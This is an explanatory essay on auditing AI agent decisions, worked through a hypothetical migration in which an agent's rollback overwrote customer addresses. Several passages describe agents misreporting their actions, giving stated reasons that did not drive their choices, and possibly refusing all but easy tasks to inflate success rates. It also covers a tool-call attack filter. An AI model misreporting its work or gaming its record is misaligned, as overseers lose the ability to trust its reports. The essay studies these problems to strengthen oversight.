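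Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined benchmark index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Readers can't see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so they can't use them to choose between these explanations.

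METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The migration company could adopt the same rule and mark each redaction with its type, the reason for it and the results it affects.

Even METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. An auditor should therefore report which requests a company refused, since a reader can't infer them from the findings.

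Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September against relying on evaluators' opaque judgment. Cotra points out that the science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for an auditor to apply.

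A single reviewer's conclusion deserves more trust when the method is well established. Any competent auditor can recompute the match result for corrupted rows, so the company loses little by showing the traces to a single person. METR, by contrast, says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic could show that evidence to a second, independent team and let both teams publish their conclusions, even if McCandlish is right that publishing the evidence itself would be dangerous.

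## How an auditor uses the record to judge a decision

Suppose the head of data approved the migration agent because its average score was 0.927. The migration then stopped halfway, and the agent tried to undo its changes but worked in the wrong database and overwrote 2,100 customer addresses in the old system. An auditor has to determine whether the approval was reasonable given what the company knew at the time. The damage alone doesn't settle this, because even an agent that recovers from 90 percent of failed runs fails to recover from one in ten.

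### The decision record

The auditor starts from the decision record. Wang and colleagues specify a record of this kind, though their prototypes implement only parts of the whole design. Adapted to the migration, with an added field for the person who decided, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the agent for the migration on 23 May |
| Decided by | The head of data, on 20 May |
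| Frozen context | The agent configuration, evaluation record and requirements, each with its version and digest |
| Rule version | Version 1 of the company's decision rule |
| Grounds | "Average score 0.927" |
| Violations and unknowns | Blank |
| Result | Approved |
| Superseded by | Empty until a later decision replaces this one |

The frozen context is a list of the exact versions that the decision relied on. It can point to stored files instead of copying them, but nobody may edit it. If the vendor updates the agent or the company changes a rule, the company creates a new context. If the company edited the old one instead, an auditor who followed a link to "the requirements" might find requirements written after the damage.

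When the company withdraws its approval, it writes a second decision record and adds the new record's number to the first. Software teams do much the same with architecture decision records, which are short documents that give the context, status and consequences of a design choice. They keep the old document and mark it as superseded.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it and challenge it, using only the record and the items it cites. A sufficient record can still describe a bad decision.

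Software can check little of this. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. The format check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope, limits and route for a challenge were all empty.

Real records have similar gaps. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained restrictions on content or accounts under the EU's Digital Services Act. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. The head of data's "Average score 0.927" would also pass a format check, but a reader could not tell from it which rule the head of data had applied.

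### Valid when relied on and valid now

Wang and colleagues keep a decision's history separate from its current status, which can be valid, invalid or unresolved. An auditor judging the May approval needs to know what was valid then, while a company planning another migration in December needs the current status.

To keep these apart, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives every fact two dates, one for when it was true and one for when the system learned it. Suppose the company marks the script-writing result as invalid in July. With only one date, an auditor could not distinguish between these explanations:

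- The provider replaced the model in July. The result was correct in May, and the head of data could rely on it.
- In July, somebody discovered that the grader had passed faulty scripts from the start. The result was already wrong in May, but the company didn't know.

If the grader was at fault, the auditor should also ask whether the company ought to have known, for example by having someone check a sample of the passes.

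A decision can also lose its justification between the approval and the start of the job. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) separates the evidence for a decision from its premises, the conditions that must remain true for the decision to stay justified. In its example, an agent decides to refund £80 for a defective order, within a limit of £100. If somebody else refunds the order first, a second refund would be a mistake, even though the agent's evidence was correct when it looked. The proposed software therefore checks the premises again before it pays.

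The migration also depended on an assumption that the old database would stay untouched. The company accepted a recovery success rate of 0.80 because its staff could start again from that database. Somebody should have checked, just before the migration began, that the agent could not alter it.

### The parts of a defensible verdict

The auditor also needs a verdict on what the agent did that night. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues divide such a verdict into five parts, each of which depends on a different dimension of auditability:

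| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Evidence in the migration case |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Action recoverability | The commands that overwrote the addresses, with their arguments |
| Its context | Lifecycle coverage | The interruption, the retries and any approvals during the night |
| Whether it complied | Policy checkability | The rule that the old database stays unchanged, and the fields needed to apply it |
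| Who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | Who assigned the job, supplied the tools and granted access |
| How far to trust the log | Evidence integrity | Signatures and linked digests, or their absence |

Each dimension has two measures, one for whether evidence exists and one for its quality or the resources it requires. For example, a log might list all forty of the agent's database commands but omit their arguments. It would score 100 percent for coverage but close to zero for fidelity, because nobody could reconstruct what the commands did.

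An auditor can check a rule only if the log entries together contain every field the rule needs. If no entry names the database that a command changed, the auditor can't tell whether the command broke the rule about the old database. The auditor should then report that the log is insufficient to decide, because assuming compliance would reward the company for poor logging.

The log must include every field at least once, but that is not always enough. If the log records the database for only one of forty commands, that entry can prove a violation if it shows the old database. But if it shows the new one, the other 39 commands could still have changed the old one.

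Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, deals with this asymmetry by extending the framework from single actions to claims about many actions. The auditor first fixes the policy version, the period, the necessary records and their writers, and the decision rule. The auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand. One email had only a confirmation in the agent's chat window, which contradicts the claim if the log of permissions is complete for the relevant period. Another email is undecidable because the firm lost an hour of that log. To support the claim, the firm would have to show that its records include every such email and that each one complied.

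The old database's change log is the best evidence about the migration because the agent doesn't write it. A single authentic entry showing that the agent overwrote an address contradicts the claim that it left the database unchanged.

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three separate experiments. In one, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects before deployment and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. These figures are only indirect evidence about auditability, and some of the findings may be false positives. In a similar scan of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, the scanner classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

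The second experiment tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed log. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. Because the set of attacks was small, up to 6 percent of similar attacks could still get through, at 95 percent confidence.

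In the third experiment, the researchers tried to identify which agent was responsible without using ordinary logs. Four to six agents had written a text together, each leaving a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words. The method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its score fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, compared with 0 to 4 percent for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, so the result may be no better than guessing unless the measure is stricter than simple accuracy. The method also works only on text, so it could not show which agent had overwritten an address.

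The same research group developed all three tools and has not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system. The experiments suggest that the separate parts are feasible, especially signed logging, but they don't establish how often an auditor would reach the right verdict.

### Records of reasons and graphs of evidence

Sometimes the decision-maker is an agent, such as a scheduling program that chooses between two migration agents. Its log may show which one it chose but not why. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes an Agent Execution Record in which the agent states its reasons as it works. For each step, the agent records its intention, what it concluded from the result, and how that changes its plan. At the end, it records a verdict with a confidence level, the steps that support the verdict, and the alternatives it rejected.

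They argue for writing reasons down immediately because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the actions. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks the listener, the program that accepts connections. It might be working through every layer of the system, or it might have noticed a clue in an error message. The command and its output would be the same in both cases.

The software in *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) captures the working agent's messages, commands, outputs and files without requiring anything extra from it. A second model groups these into pieces of work and links them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

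| | Agent Execution Records | LEDGER |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | The agent's own statements | Records captured during the session |
| Question it helps answer | Why did the agent say it took this step? | Which actions, files and checks support this claim? |
| Main risk | The agent may give the wrong reason | The second model may draw the wrong link |
| Demonstration | One worked incident and a plan for testing | Two case studies |

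In one LEDGER case study, an agent wrote a new function for NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, and ran a successful test. It then added a check for missing nodes and tested again. Its final message reported one passing run, but the LEDGER graph showed which run had tested which behaviour. If the migration agent reported that it had restored the database, an auditor could use a similar graph to look for the database comparison that should support that claim.

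There is little evidence yet of either system's benefits. Vispute and Kadam use a simplified case to estimate that a ten-step investigation would take 25 to 130 kilobytes to store, compared with 560 kilobytes for repeated snapshots of the agent's state. Kim and colleagues don't measure how often LEDGER's links are correct or whether the links help reviewers find more mistakes. But LEDGER keeps the original records beside the graph, so a reviewer can check a doubtful link, which makes it the safer starting point for an audit.

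### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

An agent may choose first and find a respectable reason afterwards. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a case in which researchers forced an agent to accept the false premise that humans do not cause climate change. The agent's final answer was almost the same as before (similarity 0.97). If the written reasoning had produced the answer, the false premise should have changed it.

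*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations by changing one factor in the question, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. An auditor could do the same by changing only the vendor's name in the information given to the scheduling program. If the program then chose another agent but still cited recovery rates as its reason, the explanation would have left out something that affected the choice.

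Nobody can rerun the head of data in this way, and people don't always keep honest records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who had falsified records or adjusted their timing.

An auditor can at least compare statements with independent logs. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reported searching in Montreal when its tool call had specified Ashburn. They propose intercepting tool calls, shell commands and file changes at a point the agent doesn't control, then comparing them with the agent's report. This can reveal that the agent misreported what it did, but not why it did it. In the case of the head of data, a file server's log could show whether anyone had opened the evaluation record before the approval.

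The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know a decision-maker's motives. It matters less for judging the approval, because the auditor can ask whether the stated grounds, even if sincere, would justify it.

### The audit of the migration approval

The auditor compares the agent configuration in the evaluation record with the one logged on the night. The dated model version and the digests of the scaffold, instructions and tools match, but the permissions differ. During the tests, the agent's account could write only to the new database, but on the night it could write to both.

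An outside witness received a digest of the requirements on 4 May, the tests ran from 11 to 15 May, and the head of data approved the agent on 20 May. The requirements therefore came before the results, and the evaluation record existed when the head of data relied on it.

All four requirements were mandatory. The assumption behind the recovery requirement stopped being true when an administrator gave the agent write access to the old database, but nobody reconsidered the requirement.

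The auditor then recalculates the match results from the stored grades and the decision rule. Script writing meets its requirement, but the other three results are undetermined, so the overall result is also undetermined, which is not enough for approval. Ignoring uncertainty would not have changed this, because nobody had tested write permissions. The company had set no requirement for the average, which was 0.927.

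The traces show that the nine successful recoveries are genuine. In the failed one, the agent sent its undo commands to the old database, which refused them because the test account had no permission to write there. The tester recorded the failure but not the refused commands, so the scores don't show this mistake. On the night of the migration, the agent made the same mistake with an account that could write to both databases.

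The approval was therefore unjustified under the company's own rule. When the auditor asks about it, the head of data adds that two other customers had recommended the agent. The decision record doesn't mention these recommendations, which would not have filled the gap in the tests anyway. According to Brandes, US courts reviewing a government agency face a similar problem and judge the agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not supply new ones. A company's auditor isn't bound by that rule and can look into the recommendations, but should report them as a later explanation.

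Several people contributed to the damage:

- The head of data approved the agent although three of the four results were undetermined.
- The person who planned the evaluation allowed only ten recovery tests, too few to establish a rate of 0.80.
- The tester did not report the refused commands.
- The administrator granted write access to a database that the agent only needed to read.

The head of data bears the main responsibility for the approval, because the undetermined results were available and the rule was clear. But the administrator's mistake was the easiest to prevent, and a read-only account would have stopped this damage whatever the tests had shown. Zhao judges responsibility separately from compliance, and holds that the logs cannot establish intent or legal responsibility. The auditor can likewise report who did what and which duties they neglected, and leave legal liability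 to a court.

### Justified decisions and lucky ones

If the run had not stopped halfway, the company would probably have called the migration a success, even though the head of data would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

| Approval | Outcome | Interpretation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | No damage | A sound decision that turned out well | Keep the records and check a sample of such approvals |
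| Justified | Damage | Bad luck within a risk the company had accepted | Repair the data, add the case to the tests, and watch whether it recurs |
| Unjustified | No damage | A lucky decision | Correct the approval process as if the data had been damaged |
| Unjustified | Damage | The migration case | Repair the data, correct the process, and find out whether a proper approval would have prevented the damage |

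Careless decisions can often turn out well. Suppose one migration in five stops halfway and the agent recovers from 90 percent of these failures. Only 2 percent of migrations would then end in a failed recovery, so a manager who ignored the evaluation record could approve dozens of migrations before anything went wrong. A company that audits only after an accident would never examine those approvals, so it should also audit a random sample of migrations that went well.

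One failure doesn't reveal much about the agent's ability either. An agent with a true recovery rate of 0.70 is three times as likely to fail a given recovery as an agent with a rate of 0.90. A failure should therefore make the company more suspicious, but either agent could fail on any particular night.

The auditor should assess the rule as well as whether the manager followed it. Otherwise, a manager who follows a poor rule would count as justified however much damage results. If the company had required a recovery rate of only 0.30 for its sole copy of the customer data, an approval could comply with the rule and still be reckless. The fault would then lie mainly with whoever set the requirement.

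### Running the tests again

An auditor who doubts a result can repeat the tests. Batzner and colleagues tried this with published HELM results for three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks. To make sure that they were comparing the same questions, they matched them by a digest of the prompt and the correct answer. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations. Many scores agreed, and the researchers could explain the largest differences better than the small ones:

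| Difference | Cause |
|---|---|
| No shared questions in three comparisons, all on the product-matching test | Found: a different version of pandas had reordered the rows |
| Published score of zero for Pythia on a reasoning test, but a low positive score in the repeat | Found: the published run had cut every answer to nothing, though the researchers had to look outside the converted record to learn why |
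| Scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, equal in only 92 to 93 percent of cases | Probably randomness in the models' choice of words |
| Smaller differences, mainly for Pythia | Not found: the model files, compression, precision or serving software could be responsible |

Some disagreement is normal even if nothing has changed. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each test, two independent runs will give the same grade on a test with this probability:

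p² + (1 − p)²

For an agent with a recovery rate of 0.90, the probability that two runs of the same test receive the same grade is 0.82. An auditor who repeated the ten recovery tests should therefore expect about two grades to change. Agreement would be higher if some tests were always easy and others always hard.

The total number of passes can also change when an auditor repeats the tests. Suppose the agent originally passed nine of ten tests and passes seven when they are repeated. If its ability had not changed and it passed 16 of the 20 tests in all, the first run would beat the second by at least two passes about 29 percent of the time. The drop is therefore no reason to accuse the company of inventing its result. The auditor would need many more tests to distinguish a false record from ordinary variation.

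Before a rerun, the auditor should pin the versions of the agent and the test software. Zhao also recommends comparing the result with a trivial baseline, and warns that a successful rerun doesn't show that the result will hold in a new deployment. If the provider has withdrawn the model, an exact rerun is impossible. Vispute and Kadam suggest replaying old cases with another model and the recorded tool outputs, which helps compare how the two models reason. But the replay can't continue properly if the new model sends a command that the old one never sent, because there is no recorded reply.

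A rerun also produces new evidence. If the auditor ran 100 recovery tests in September and the agent passed 95, the company could use the result for its next migration. The approval in May would still be unjustified, because the head of data didn't have that result then.

### Auditing many decisions at once

One job can't show whether a claimed success rate of 0.90 was right, but many jobs can. Suppose an auditor collects 200 tasks that companies assigned to agents whose records claimed a success rate of at least 0.90. The agents succeeded in 168 of them, a rate of 0.84. If the true rate were 0.90, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, would be:

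√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 200) = 0.021

The observed rate is 0.06 below the claim, or about 2.8 standard errors. If the true rate were 0.90, a result this low would occur about 0.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0.783 to 0.884, so the claim would be "not met" under the migration company's rule.

This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If they came in groups of five from the same database, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.25, the design effect would be 2. The gap would then be only 2.0 standard errors, which is much less convincing.

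Even a real gap between test scores and live performance doesn't prove that anyone falsified a record. The live tasks may have been harder than the tests, or somebody may have changed the agents' configurations after testing. Companies may also have picked agents for their high observed scores. Some of those scores would have been high by luck, so the agents would tend to do worse afterwards. That effect is weaker if the claims were lower bounds than if they were point estimates.

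The auditor can look for the cause by dividing the tasks into groups. For instance, the agents might have succeeded in 144 of 160 tasks with small databases (90%) and 24 of 40 with large ones (60%). This would suggest that the tests covered small databases and that companies applied the results too widely. Because such a difference can arise by chance, the auditor should choose the groups in advance or confirm the difference on new tasks.

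Zhao's approach can help check whether companies follow their approval rules. For example, an auditor could examine the claim that every migration last year had a "met" result for each mandatory requirement before it began. The approval in May alone would contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor would need a complete list of migrations from an independent source, such as the hosting provider, because the company could have left some out of its own list.

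### Refused tasks and missing outcomes

The 200 tasks include only those that somebody assigned. Suppose there were 300 requests, and the agents or the people in charge refused 100 of them. Nobody knows how those 100 would have turned out, so the success rate over all requests could be anywhere from 0.56, if the agents would have failed every one, to 0.89, if they would have succeeded every time. The observed 0.84 therefore describes only the accepted tasks and may be a poor guide for a company that plans to accept more.

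Refusing tasks can be good judgment. If an agent turned down jobs it would have failed, its success rate on accepted tasks is a fair measure of how it performs when it chooses carefully. But an agent could get the same rate by refusing everything except easy jobs. An auditor who sees only the outcomes can't tell which happened, or how many of the refused jobs the agent would have completed.

A company can check refusals by giving agents a random sample of the refused tasks in a safe setting. For a database migration, the setting could be a copy of the database with no connection to the live system. The record should include each refusal with its reason, the date and the agent configuration, so the auditor knows which tasks to sample from.

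Outcomes can also be missing because it is too early to know them. A customer may discover a wrong address only when a parcel fails to arrive, months after the company has recorded the migration as a success. This delay makes the newest tasks look more successful than they are. The auditor can reduce this bias by giving every task the same amount of time, such as six months, before counting its outcome.
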